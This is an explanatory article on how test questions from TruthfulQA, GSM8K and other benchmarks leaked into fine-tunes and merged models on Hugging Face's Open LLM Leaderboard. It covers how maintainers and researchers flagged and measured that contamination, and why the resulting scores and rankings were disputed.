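# Contamination and model merging on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard

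## How the leaderboard worked and why developers wanted a high rank

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of large language models that ran from 2023 to March 2025 on the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It covered only open-weight models, whose weights (the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour) anyone can download. Hugging Face put every model through the same automated tests and ranked the models by average score. Version 1 of the leaderboard ran until June 2024, when the company replaced all of the tests and launched version 2.

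By the end of Version 1, small models that developers had fine-tuned or merged ranked above much larger ones. Many of these small models were derived from models trained on the test questions. The rankings resulted in large part from how models entered the leaderboard and how it combined their six scores into one.

### Why Hugging Face built it

The leaderboard began as an internal tool. In 2023, a Hugging Face team working on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for turning a raw language model into a chatbot, tried to reproduce the scores in other groups' papers and found it nearly impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, papers and marketing releases gave scores without reproducible code, and mostly used prompts or settings that favoured the model. So the team tested a few models by hand and posted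 the results. Clémentine Fourrier, later the lead maintainer, said in the Latent Space podcast interview *Benchmarks 201* that the community took the project over. After a month and a half, she and the engineer Nathan Habib got the job of turning it into a production system.

A dispute in June 2023 showed how hard it was to compare models' scores. Users noticed that LLaMA, a Meta model that then led the ranking, had a far lower score on MMLU than Meta had published. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects. Hugging Face looked into the gap and reported in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* that three different programs were in use for what everyone called "MMLU".

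They differed because a language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and there are several ways to turn those probabilities into an answer to a multiple-choice question. The original MMLU code, written by researchers at Berkeley, compared the probabilities of the four letters A, B, C and D and took the highest, even if the model would have continued with another token, such as "Zygote". In HELM, a test suite from Stanford, the model had to produce the right letter as its next token, so "Zygote" got no credit. The leaderboard used the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which computed the probability of each complete answer, letter and text together, and picked the most likely. The prompts also differed slightly. For instance, the Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices".

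These are some of the scores that Hugging Face got, in percent, from the same models on the same questions:

| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The number in a model's name is its size, so 65B means 65 billion weights. LLaMA-65B beats Falcon-40B by almost 8 points with the original code and loses to it by about 4 with the Harness. Falcon-7B scores about what random guessing among four options would earn (25) in the first column, but slightly higher than LLaMA-7B in the last. All of these scores are correct, but they can't be compared across columns, and a reader who saw only an MMLU score of 63.6 in one paper and 52.7 in another had no way to know that. Fourrier later said that changes to the prompt format alone could move MMLU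 scores by 30 points out of 100.

Hugging Face kept the Harness, whose contributors had meanwhile rewritten its MMLU code to match the original, and began rerunning all the models. From then on, it tested every model with the same program, prompts and kind of hardware. This made scores comparable and gave developers an exact and stable description of what their models had to do well on.

### From submission to score

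Entering a model was free and took little effort. A user typed the name of a model that was public on Hugging Face's site and chose the revision and numerical precision to test. The model needed an open licence. It also had to load in Transformers, Hugging Face's standard software library, without custom code, because the company did not want to run strangers' programs on its machines.

The model then joined a first-come, first-served queue. Hugging Face ran the tests on spare capacity in its research cluster at the lowest priority, so any internal job could displace a leaderboard job, and the queue sometimes stalled. Even so, the free compute was valuable. In mid-2024, just after version 2 started, Fourrier estimated that a run took about two hours for a 7B model and twenty for a 70B one, on machines that rent for about $100 an hour, or roughly $200 and $2,000 per run. Some users submitted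 many variants of a model at once.

When a model's turn came, Hugging Face tested it with a fixed version of the Harness, while EleutherAI kept developing the program. The leaderboard then showed the model's score on each test and the average.

Version 1 opened with four tests. In the autumn of 2023 clefourrier (2023), in *NEW! OpenLLMLeaderboard 2023 fall update*, announced three more, and Hugging Face ran over 2,000 models again to fill in the new columns. One of the three, a reading-comprehension test with some arithmetic called DROP, lasted about three weeks. The Harness stopped reading a model's answer at the first full stop, so a model that tried to write 12.25 got credit for writing 12, which was wrong. Fixing this would have meant repeating more than half of the work, according to Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard: DROP deep dive*, and the company dropped the test. Six remained:

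| Test | What a model has to do | Joined | Separate training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer grade-school science questions. | Launch, 2023 | Yes |
| HellaSwag | Pick the plausible next step in an everyday scene, which people get right about 95% of the time. | Launch, 2023 | Yes |
| MMLU | Answer questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. | Launch, 2023 | Only a few sample questions per subject, plus material from other tests |
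| TruthfulQA | Avoid repeating falsehoods that are common online. | Launch, 2023 | No |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two words fits a blank, where the wrong word changes the meaning of the sentence. | Autumn 2023 | Yes |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school word problems in several steps and write out the answer. | Autumn 2023 | Yes |

The first five are multiple-choice tests, and only GSM8K requires the model to write its own answer. The Harness also showed the model solved examples before most questions, 25 for ARC and 5 for MMLU.

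A training set is a batch of questions that the makers of a test release for practice, separate from the ones that are scored. Using it is legitimate. The leaderboard's own baseline for GSM8K was the score of a 6B model after 50 passes through the GSM8K training set, according to the About page of Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard*. TruthfulQA has no training set. All of its questions are scored, so a developer who trains on them is training on the test.

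Nothing stopped anyone from doing that, because the questions and answers were public. Anyone could read MMLU in a viewer on Hugging Face's site. The About page gave a command for rerunning an evaluation on one's own computer, which downloaded the same questions and answers. Hugging Face also published a record of inputs and outputs for each model it tested, and the *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* still holds 7,059 datasets, most of them such records. This openness was the point of the project, because the team had set out to replace scores that outsiders could not reproduce. A secret test would have been harder to train on, but outsiders would also have had more trouble checking the scores.

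The leaderboard ranked models by the simple average of their scores on six tests. A 12-point gain on TruthfulQA alone would raise a model's average by 2 points. When the leaderboard had only four tests, the same gain would have raised it by 3.

A gain of 2 points in the average score could move a model up many places. On 1 August 2023 the South Korean start-up Upstage (2023) announced that it had taken first place with an average of 72.3, ahead of a model with 71.4. Because the average covered four tests, an extra 3.6 points on any one of them would equal that 0.9-point lead. Further down, where hundreds and later thousands of models had similar scores, a 2-point gain probably moved a model past far more competitors than it did at the top.

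### How developers made their models

Training a language model from scratch, which produces a base model such as LLaMA or Falcon, takes a great deal of computing power. Hobbyists and small companies mostly started from a base model that someone else had paid to train.

The usual next step was fine-tuning, which means training the existing model further on a much smaller dataset, such as a collection of instructions with good responses. The resulting model is called a fine-tune. Direct preference optimization (DPO) became an especially popular way to fine-tune models in late 2023. It uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and adjusts the model to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The older method also needed a separate model to grade the answers. DPO doesn't need one, as Raschka explained in *Tackling Hallucinations, Boosting Reasoning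 Abilities, and New Insights into the Transformer Architecture*, but someone still has to produce the pairs.

To merge models, a developer combines the weights of two or more existing models into a new one, usually without any training. The new model, called a merge, can then be fine-tuned or merged again. By June 2024, Hugging Face was describing some top-ranked models as the products of more than 20 successive fine-tuning and merging steps.

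NeuralMarcoro14-7B, from January 2024, is a short chain of this kind. Its developer, mlabonne, merged existing models and then applied DPO to the merge. The model card, Hugging Face's *NeuralMarcoro14-7B* (2024), reports the effect of the DPO step on a different group of tests. TruthfulQA rose by 1.79 points and Bigbench, a reasoning collection, by 1.26, while the other two scores each fell by 0.07. Gains from fine-tuning could be that uneven, and a plain average counted them equally whichever test they came from.

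Contamination means training a model on the test questions it will later face, or on close copies of them. It can be deliberate, or it can happen because a developer downloads a large dataset compiled by someone else and doesn't notice that it contains test questions, as happened with GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions in some fine-tuning datasets. Either way, the score no longer reliably measures the skill being tested, since a model that has memorised the answer to one word problem may not be able to solve another. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Hugging Face team, was not very worried in the leaderboard's early months. "I don't think anyone knowingly corrupts their evaluation data," he wrote in Interconnects' *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, adding that nobody can check everything in text scraped from the whole internet. He was thinking mostly of big laboratories and their web scrapes,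 but contamination on the leaderboard came largely from small fine-tuning datasets, which are much easier to read through.

### What a high rank brought

Upstage counted over 500 models submitted to the leaderboard at the start of August 2023. By June 2024, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500. It also reported over 2 million unique visitors in ten months, with around 300,000 people a month using the leaderboard or joining its discussions.

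Hugging Face's guidance, whose wording mariagrandury corrected in *Fix typos in About and FAQ sections*, was to look at base models separately, compare fine-tuning methods under equal conditions, and check a model against others in its category. A high rank in the whole table was easier to advertise than the results of these narrower comparisons.

For hobbyists the reward was mostly recognition, along with free testing. When the leaderboard closed in 2025, a user named Quazim0t0 thanked the team for the incentive to make better models, fondly remembered reaching 112th place, and asked whether anyone knew a good way to test models privately. Others advertised their rank on their Hugging Face model cards. mlabonne introduced NeuralMarcoro14-7B as the best 7B model on the leaderboard, and had already made the same claim for its parent model on the *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* card.

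A start-up could hope that a high rank would help it raise money. Fourrier said that start-ups sometimes wrote to thank the team because a high rank had got them a funding round. She didn't name them, and investors surely considered other things too, but the founders evidently thought the rank had helped. Upstage's case is better documented. In an August 2023 press release, it called its model the best in the world and immediately turned to its prospects in the market for private AI systems. It also claimed that the model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by 72.3 to 71.9. Hugging Face could not have run GPT-3.5 through the Harness, because OpenAI never released the weights, so the 71.9 must have come from a different setup. Given the MMLU affair, a 0.4-point lead across two setups means very little. In December 2023 Upstage ranked first again, with a smaller model called Solar that scored 74.2.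 Asia Business Daily (2023) reported that the company was praised for this result when it won a start-up award. Amazon's *Upstage Launches Small Language Model on AWS*, a press release about the model's arrival on Amazon's cloud service, also mentioned it.

Large companies also wanted the attention, though they needed it less. On 30 November 2023, Intel published the headline "Intel neural-chat-7b Model Achieves Top Ranking on LLM Leaderboard!" Intel sells processors, and the first line of its model card, *Neural-Chat-v3-1*, named its Gaudi 2 chip as the hardware used for fine-tuning, so a good rank for the model also advertised the chip. Companies still wanted the attention after version 1. Within days of the redesign in June 2024, The Star (2024) ran a story from the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, on how well Alibaba's Qwen models had done in the new ranking.

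## How test questions entered fine-tunes and spread through merges

Much of the contamination that users traced on version 1 came from UltraFeedback and Nectar, two public DPO datasets that contained questions from TruthfulQA. Developers fine-tuned small models on them, and others merged the results. By early 2024, many of the highest-ranked 7B models had one or both datasets in their lineage.

### TruthfulQA in two popular datasets

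In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, instead of human raters. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public sources and had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To cover truthfulness, the team deliberately included all the questions from TruthfulQA. These questions were useful for training because they tend to elicit popular falsehoods, but including them became a problem when developers tested the resulting models on the same questions.

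Hugging Face then published a "binarized" version, which kept only the pairs of answers that DPO needs. This version trained a model to assign higher probability to the answers GPT-4 preferred for each question, although it didn't include TruthfulQA's own answer options. The leaderboard scored TruthfulQA by the probability a model assigned to each of those options.

Nathan Lambert, who had previously doubted that anyone knowingly corrupted their evaluation data, was early to report that the UltraFeedback dataset contained questions from TruthfulQA. Posting as natolambert in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, he told the maintainers that Hugging Face's own chatbot, Zephyr-7b-beta, had been trained on the dataset, as had a model he was helping to build at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Fourrier asked for a list of affected models, but none followed, and she closed the discussion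 for inactivity. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes the overlap among known cases of contamination, found by searching for runs of eight matching words.

The issue came up again in a longer discussion, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Nectar labels the source of each example, so anyone could look up the ones from TruthfulQA. One user went through the leaderboard's top 20 and listed ten suspect models. Eight seemed to derive from a single Nectar fine-tune, LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO. The other two, Upstage's SOLAR and a fine-tune of it, were listed by mistake, because Upstage had used AI2's cleaned copy of UltraFeedback, which left out the TruthfulQA prompts. The maintainers tested models from the list, found contamination with TruthfulQA, and announced flags.

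It is harder to tell how many points the test questions added. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained one 13B model by DPO on many different datasets. These are some of its TruthfulQA scores:

| Training data | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 |
| UltraFeedback without the TruthfulQA prompts | 69.3 |
| Nectar | 68.2 |
| Posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site | 67.4 |
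| Only UltraFeedback's 811 TruthfulQA prompts | 55.7 |

The cleaned dataset gave the best result, and training only on the test questions gave a slightly worse score than no training. However, the run on test questions was very short, and the team used the form of TruthfulQA in which a model writes its own answer, while the leaderboard used multiple choice.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, used the leaderboard's form of TruthfulQA and got a similar result. DPO on cleaned UltraFeedback alone, without the test questions, raised the score of Upstage's model by 14 points, from 57.93 to 72.04. Neither team trained the same model on the full UltraFeedback for comparison, so the extra benefit of the leaked questions remains unknown. But a sudden jump on TruthfulQA after DPO does not prove contamination.

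### MetaMathQA and practice for GSM8K

Users also suspected contamination with GSM8K. The dataset most often involved was MetaMathQA, which its makers built from training sets rather than test sets. According to *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), it holds 395,000 samples that GPT-3.5 produced from the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a harder collection. About 155,000 are new worked solutions and 130,000 are rephrased questions. The rest hide one of the numbers in a problem, supply the answer and ask for the missing number.

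This worked very well. *MetaMath* (2023) reported 66.5% on GSM8K for a 7B model, 11.5 points above the best earlier open model. The method was within the rules, but a model that has seen hundreds of thousands of variations on one kind of problem may be no better at other mathematics than a model that scores much lower on GSM8K.

Upstage kept further from the test by avoiding GSM8K and rephrasing only MATH questions, using much the same method as the MetaMath team. Adding these questions to the training mix raised the GSM8K score from 57.32 to 64.14. Similar questions can therefore produce a gain of nearly 7 points, and the score alone is not enough to tell such a gain from one due to the GSM8K training set or leaked test questions.

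### What averaging does to memorised answers

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Each weight in the new model is a mix of the corresponding weights in parents A and B, with a mixing factor t between 0 and 1:

merge = (1 − t) · A + t · B

SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), the formula behind many of the leaderboard's merges, treats the two sets of weights as arrows and moves along the arc between them instead of the straight line:

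merge = [sin((1 − t)θ) / sin θ] · A + [sin(tθ) / sin θ] · B

Here θ is the angle between A and B, and the result moves from A at t = 0 to B at t = 1. When θ is small, SLERP is almost the same as the plain average. At an angle of 10 degrees and t = 0.5, it multiplies each parent by 0.502 instead of 0.5. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so θ is usually small for two fine-tunes of the same base, and the plain average is a good approximation of SLERP.

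Now write each parent as the base model plus a change, as Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, do. An equal average of the two is then:

merge = base + ½ · (change in A) + ½ · (change in B)

Averaging two models' weights preserves a change in full if both parents contain it, and halves it if only one does. Averaging the result with another model that lacks the change leaves a quarter of it.

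Halving a weight change does not necessarily halve the number of memorised answers. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 3,000 news articles each, 1,000 of which were the same for all three. They measured memorisation with a ratio that is 1 for the original GPT-2 and falls as a model memorises more. Each copy scored 0.22 on the articles it had trained on. A model made by averaging the three copies' weights scored 0.24 on the shared articles, so it kept almost all of the memorisation there, but about 0.66 on the articles that only one copy had seen.

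In a second experiment, Zaman and colleagues took six copies of BERT, an older Google model, and planted a different shortcut in each, such as a special token that gave away the right label. The averaged model lost nearly all the shortcuts but did slightly better than the separate copies on the underlying task. They tested only these two small models and only plain averaging, but both results fit the arithmetic.

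Some leaderboard users thought contamination built up with every merge. One complained of "mergers of mergers" with eight or more ancestors, and another asked whether merging created an ever-increasing error. Averaging alone shouldn't do that, because it preserves what both parents memorised and weakens what only one of them did. If one parent has memorised TruthfulQA answers and the other GSM8K answers, the merge retains some of each, but more weakly.

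But contamination could persist through many rounds of merging, because developers tended to pick parents that shared it. They merged the highest scorers, many of which descended from the same few models. Maxime Labonne, who posts as mlabonne, automated the choice. His "automerger" picked two models at random from the leaderboard's top 20 and merged them, according to *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*. The user who complained of mergers of mergers also said that people fine-tuned on contaminated data between merges. That would add new contamination, which seems a better explanation for any build-up than the merging.

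### From una-cybertron to NeuralBeagle14

The best-documented family runs through Marcoroni-7B-v3. *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, by rishiraj, described the first part of its lineage, and other users in the discussion described the rest.

| Model | How it came about | Status in the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| una-cybertron-7b-v2 | Fine-tune by fblgit | Suspected. The maintainers had flagged a later version, v3-OMA, but not this one. |
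| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | Merge by Q-bert, with una-cybertron-7b-v2 as a parent | Suspected, and derived from a suspected model |
| Marcoroni-7B-v3 | DPO on the model above, by AIDC-ai-business | Suspected, not flagged, deleted by then |
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Labonne's merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 with Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | Derived |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Fine-tune of the model above, by the company Argilla | Derived |
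| Beagle14-7B | Labonne's merge of the model above with UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1, itself suspected | Derived |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Labonne's fine-tune of Beagle14-7B | Derived |

Nobody in this chain admitted to training on test questions, and the case against Marcoroni-7B-v3 was circumstantial. Its developer hadn't explained the DPO step. One user called the model's 5-point gain over its parent on TruthfulQA "simply not possible", but SOLAR's 14-point gain on cleaned data shows that such gains are possible, although Marcoroni's parent probably had less room for improvement. The link to una-cybertron is a better reason for suspicion, because rishiraj reported that the version in Marcoroni's lineage shared a training dataset with the flagged version.

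If all the merges were equal averages, a change found only in Marcoroni-7B-v3 would reach Marcoro14-7B-slerp at half strength and Beagle14-7B at a quarter. But UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 comes from the same developer as una-cybertron, and if it had memorised the same answers, averaging it into Beagle14-7B would have preserved them.

Labonne accepted the criticism. "I'm embarrassed I inadvertently spread contaminated models," he wrote, and he asked for all of these models to be flagged, including his own. He began merging again from parent models he considered healthier, starting with Darewin-7B. The current merges still seemed to him to perform better than uncontaminated models, and several users agreed, based on their own experience with chat and storytelling.

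### Turdus, an admitted case

In January 2024 most of the argument was about suspicion and ancestry, but one developer said openly that he had contaminated a model. Hromada (2024), in *Turdus*, took Labonne's NeuralMarcoro14-7B and ran DPO on about 1,200 prompts, mostly modified versions of Winogrande questions, for a single pass. He presented the result as a less contaminated version of an earlier model, Garrulus, and asked readers to look at the other five tests before they called for a flag:

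| Test | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | Turdus |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 71.42 | 73.38 |
| HellaSwag | 87.59 | 88.56 |
| MMLU | 64.84 | 64.52 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.64 | 67.11 |
| GSM8K | 70.74 | 67.70 |
| Average of the five | 72.05 | 72.25 |

Oddly, training on Winogrande seems to have improved the scores on three other tests, all of them multiple-choice like Winogrande. The score on GSM8K, the only test where a model has to write out its answer, fell by 3 points. Perhaps the training taught the model something about picking between options rather than about science or truthfulness. But this is a single run, and ARC has only about 1,200 questions, so chance alone could move a score on it by more than a point. The gain of 0.2 in the five-test average is far too small to show that the model improved.

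Other developers soon merged Turdus and Garrulus into new models. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed merges of the two models, merges of those merges, and one developer's whole series of successive Turdus merges. By his count, every 7B model that then ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. Most of the developers had listed Turdus or Garrulus as a parent on their model cards, which let him trace the merges. The maintainers flagged the models he cited.

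An earlier admission concerned ReasonixPajama-3B-HF, a 3B model that scored 55.42 on TruthfulQA, higher than many models several times its size. Its author, Fredithefish, told the maintainers in the discussion *truthfulqa* that the training data included parts of ARC and TruthfulQA. Fredithefish seems not to have thought of this as cheating, and blamed the model's poor ARC score on formatting the answers wrongly. The maintainers flagged the model, according to *Suspiciously High TruthfulQA of Fredithefish/ReasonixPajama-3B-HF*.

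### How much of a high score contamination explains

One of the flagged models, go-bruins-v2.1.1, had an average score of about 75. A user named Phil337 estimated from his own tests that its real score was around 66. Several things besides contamination could have contributed to the estimated gap of about nine points.

One possible explanation is luck. When developers enter hundreds of similar models, some will score above their true level. The size of this effect can be roughly estimated from the sizes of the tests, though none of the studies named here provides this estimate. The tests range from 817 questions for TruthfulQA, according to AIMS's *TruthfulQA-MC*, to about 14,000 for MMLU. At the scores typical of top 7B models, the six-test average has a standard error of roughly 0.4 points. Among 1,000 equally good models with independent errors, the luckiest would score about 1.4 points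 too high. The true figure must be lower, because the models all answered the same questions and closely related models tend to miss the same ones. Luck could therefore decide the order at the top of the table, but it accounts for only a small part of nine points.

Merging may also have made some models better. Hitit and colleagues merged random selections from twelve public fine-tunes of each of four base models and ran 16 tests on the merges. Only Task Arithmetic, which adds the fine-tunes' changes to the base model, reliably helped. Even with this method, merges of two fine-tunes beat the base model only about half the time, and the average gain was practically zero. Merges of all twelve gained about 1 point. The study did not test SLERP, and leaderboard developers chose high-scoring parents rather than random ones, so the developers' results may have been somewhat better.

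*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) evaluated SLERP on tests from version 2. SLERP was the best of the five methods compared, but the merged models still mostly scored between their two parents. In Upstage's experiments, which used the version 1 tests, one merge beat the better of its parents by 0.23 points, another did so by 0.27, and a third scored between its parents. Gains like these could add up over 20 steps if each one were real, but when a developer keeps whichever merge scores highest, a good deal of the apparent gain will be due to chance.

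In January 2025, Alex Turner pointed out in *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) that simple rules could in theory score 79.6% on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form without reading the questions. One rule is to discard any answer that implies another answer on the list, because only one can be correct. Another is to pick the odd one out. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) replied with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, which introduced a version with two options per question. Nearly all models scored higher on it than on the old version, which suggests that they had not been using the extra options as clues. Evans and Lin had helped create the original test, and the three concluded that past results were probably valid.

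Turner's rules also require comparing all the options, so they can't have inflated scores on the leaderboard, which scored each answer separately. A simpler habit of favoring negative answers could have inflated them. According to *Judging by the cover*, 25% of TruthfulQA's true answers open with a negation, against 6% of the false ones, so a fine-tune that makes a model readier to say "No" will tend to gain points. Phil337 had complained about this in *Reasoning behind including TruthfulQA?*. He found that models with high TruthfulQA scores denied more true statements, for example that an actress had appeared in one of her films.

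GSM8K probably accounts for the largest part of the nine points. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, the official chat version of the base model behind many of these merges, averaged 65.7 on the leaderboard, very close to what Phil337 considered the real level of go-bruins. It scored 40 on GSM8K, while go-bruins scored 71, and that difference alone adds about 5 points to the average. Leaked test questions could have produced it, but so could training on MetaMathQA, which was permitted and had brought a 7B model to 66.5. Phil337 complained more specifically that go-bruins scored at least 5 points too high on each of ARC, TruthfulQA and GSM8K, which would add at least 2.5 points to the average.

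## Detecting and flagging contaminated models, and the dispute over the scores

At first the maintainers relied on users to report models with inflated scores, and they kept a list of flagged models by hand. This was enough for a while. In *Dataset for models confirmed to have training data contaminated with evaluation data*, CoreyMorris asked for a downloadable version of the list but mentioned that there were only a handful of such models. The maintainers pointed to the file where they kept it. They ruled out automatic flags because people might use them against competitors' models.

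After the reports about Nectar in December 2023, the maintainers flagged the models they had found contaminated and announced in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets* that the leaderboard would hide flagged models by default. The models stayed on Hugging Face's site. Hugging Face's *FAQ* defined flagging as a way to report "unfair performance", which included training on the test data and copying someone else's model without credit. Developers could contest a flag by opening a discussion.

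The maintainers checked each reported model individually and usually gave the developer a week to reply if the case was ambiguous. Each entry in the list of flagged models linked to the discussion behind it, as in Habib's *flag model*, a small change to the leaderboard's code. The maintainers seldom flagged models that their developers had already deleted, so Marcoroni-7B-v3, the suspected ancestor of many merges, disappeared without a flag. In *Any updates on redesigning the leaderboard?*, TNTOutburst asked what had become of the plans from December. The maintainers answered that they had put the contamination work on hold to finish another evaluation tool, and that they were "stretched quite thin" and hoped to hire an intern.

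### What the contamination test measured

The maintainers had not finished their own tool and did not release it at the time. Users turned to a public script by Weijia Shi, who had co-written a paper on detecting training data. The script uses the suspect model and a reference model, often the one the suspect model was derived from. For each test item, the reference model generates up to 100 alternative texts. The script compares how predictable the real item and these alternatives are to the suspect model, then gives the item a number. A number near 0 means the suspect model predicts the real text unusually well, as it would if it had been trained on it.

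The final output is the share of items with a number below 0.1. According to the instructions in *Detect-Pretrain-Code-Contamination*, a copy of the script, a model with a share above 0.85 was highly likely to have been trained on the dataset.

One user ran the script on trinity-v1, a flagged merge, and got 0.95 for GSM8K. This means that 95% of the items, or about 1,250 if the user ran all 1,319, looked unusually predictable. It is easy to misread the figure as a 95% probability of contamination, or as the portion of the test that had leaked. It also gives no indication of how many points the model gained. These are some of the results that users reported for GSM8K:

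| Model | Reference model | Share of items below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, a base model | LLaMA-7B | 0.91 |
| MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling | LLaMA-7B | 0.99 |
| meow, a fine-tune of SOLAR | LLaMA-7B | 0.95 |
| trinity-v1 | Mistral-7B | 0.95 |
| luxia-21.4b-alignment-v1.2 | InternLM2-20B | 0.34 |

Mistral-7B, the base model for most of the top-ranked small models, was already above the test's threshold. Yeyito, who ran a free public version of the test, reports in *Tool* that most Mistral fine-tunes scored around 0.95, and attributes this to the base model plus further training on GSM8K data and paraphrases such as MetaMathQA. Trinity-v1's score of 0.95 is therefore very weak evidence of what its developers did. The case for flagging it was based on the TruthfulQA questions in its lineage.

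Other problems with the method came up in Yeyito's *Worries that I have with this implementation*. A user there couldn't find the 0.85 threshold in the paper the script was supposedly based on, and thought the script computed a different quantity from the paper's. Yeyito replied that the threshold came from Shi's code, and that on four benchmarks the test had correctly classified models known to be clean or contaminated. GSM8K was not one of the four. To save memory, Yeyito had also halved the number of alternative texts for GSM8K, which could shift a result by 0.04, the whole gap between Mistral-7B and trinity-v1. On Winogrande nearly every model scored 0.01 or 0.02, and Yeyito withdrew that part of the test as broken.

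In June 2024 a misread test result led the maintainers to flag luxia-21.4b, a model from the company Saltlux. In *FLAG*, fblgit (2024), the developer of the UNA models, compared two versions of luxia, got 0.29 on GSM8K, and took this to mean that contamination had risen by 29%. Saltlux didn't answer within the week, and the maintainers flagged the model. The company then explained that the newer version descended from InternLM2-20B, and that with this model as the reference the result was 0.34, far below 0.85. It had retrained luxia to write fewer colons because the leaderboard's software stopped reading a GSM8K answer at the first colon. The maintainers accepted that learning the right format could make test items more predictable without any leak, and removed the flag.

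Users repeatedly asked for a test of every model on the leaderboard. The maintainers said this would take a lot of computing power, because the script needs the probability of each token. They had not saved those probabilities, so they would have had to run thousands of models again. They would also have needed a suitable reference for each model, and merges of deleted or unnamed parents often had none. Yeyito could only test models up to 10.7B parameters and soon stopped because of the cost.

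Another proposal, in *Eval models for data contamination?*, was to sort the test questions by whether they appear in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compare each model's accuracy on the two groups. This would have required no extra runs, and the maintainers added it to their backlog. But it would only have detected leaks through web scrapes, so it would have missed contamination from a fine-tuning dataset like Nectar.

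### Comparing scores on new questions

In the luxia dispute, fblgit suggested changing small details in the GSM8K problems, such as apples to carrots, to see which answers a model still got right. A research team had just published a more careful version of this idea. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, tested 20 models from established developers on a benchmark and on a set of similar questions. They then fitted a curve H that predicts the benchmark score from the score on the similar questions. A model's excess is:

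excess = actual benchmark score − H(score on the similar questions)

In their illustration, a model gets 60% on the similar questions, and the curve predicts 37% on the benchmark. The model actually gets 72%, so its excess is 35 points.

The team tested the method on 61 models it had deliberately contaminated. The method flagged 60 of them, while Shi's script with the 0.85 threshold flagged 10. A result below 0.85 was therefore weak evidence that a model was clean, and Saltlux's result of 0.34 was weaker evidence than the maintainers assumed.

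Dekoninck and colleagues also tested the three 7B models that led their size class on 4 May 2024: Mistroll-7b-v2.2, Experiment26-7b and multi_verse_model. These are the estimated excesses in points, next to the highest that the team reported as significant for any other public model:

| Benchmark | Similar questions | The three leaders | Highest other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | New problems of the same kind, written by GPT-4 Turbo | 7.2 to 7.6 | 8.3 (Mistral-7B) |
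| GSM8K | MathQA, a multiple-choice test | 29.3 to 29.8 | 48.8 (StableLM-2-Zephyr-3B) |
| ARC | SciQ, another science test | 22.1 to 22.4 | 12.6 (Qwen-1.5-72B chat) |
| HellaSwag | LAMBADA, where a model predicts the last word of a passage | 12.1 to 13.1 | 11.4 (InternLM2-Math-Base-7B) |

The gap between the three leaders' scores on GSM8K and on new problems in the same style was no larger than the gap for Mistral-7B, from which all three probably descend. Mistral-7B scored 39 on GSM8K and the leaders about 74.5, so nearly all of the improvement seems to have carried over to problems they could not have seen. That fits training on MetaMathQA better than it fits memorising test answers. The large gap between their GSM8K and MathQA scores is weaker evidence, because MathQA doesn't let models write out their reasoning, and other small models trained for step-by-step maths had gaps at least as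 large.

The ARC result is harder to dismiss, because the leaders' advantage on ARC mostly disappeared on another science test, and the effect was almost twice as large as for any other model. But leaked questions need not be the cause. Dekoninck and colleagues define contamination as any inflated score that doesn't generalise, whatever the cause, and suggest that developers may have produced it by choosing merge settings based on benchmark scores. They did not test TruthfulQA, where users had the best evidence of leaks.

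Xiao and Cheng (2026) reused the same data in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* to test whether contamination changes the order of models as well as their scores. They ranked 47 public models, mostly from large developers, on the original questions of four benchmarks and then on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than three places. When they added deliberately contaminated models to a GSM8K ranking, one fell 17 places on the paraphrased questions and another fell 10. A ranking can therefore stay much the same if every model has had some exposure to the test. Version 1's ranking was more vulnerable, because models with TruthfulQA questions in their lineage competed with models that had none.

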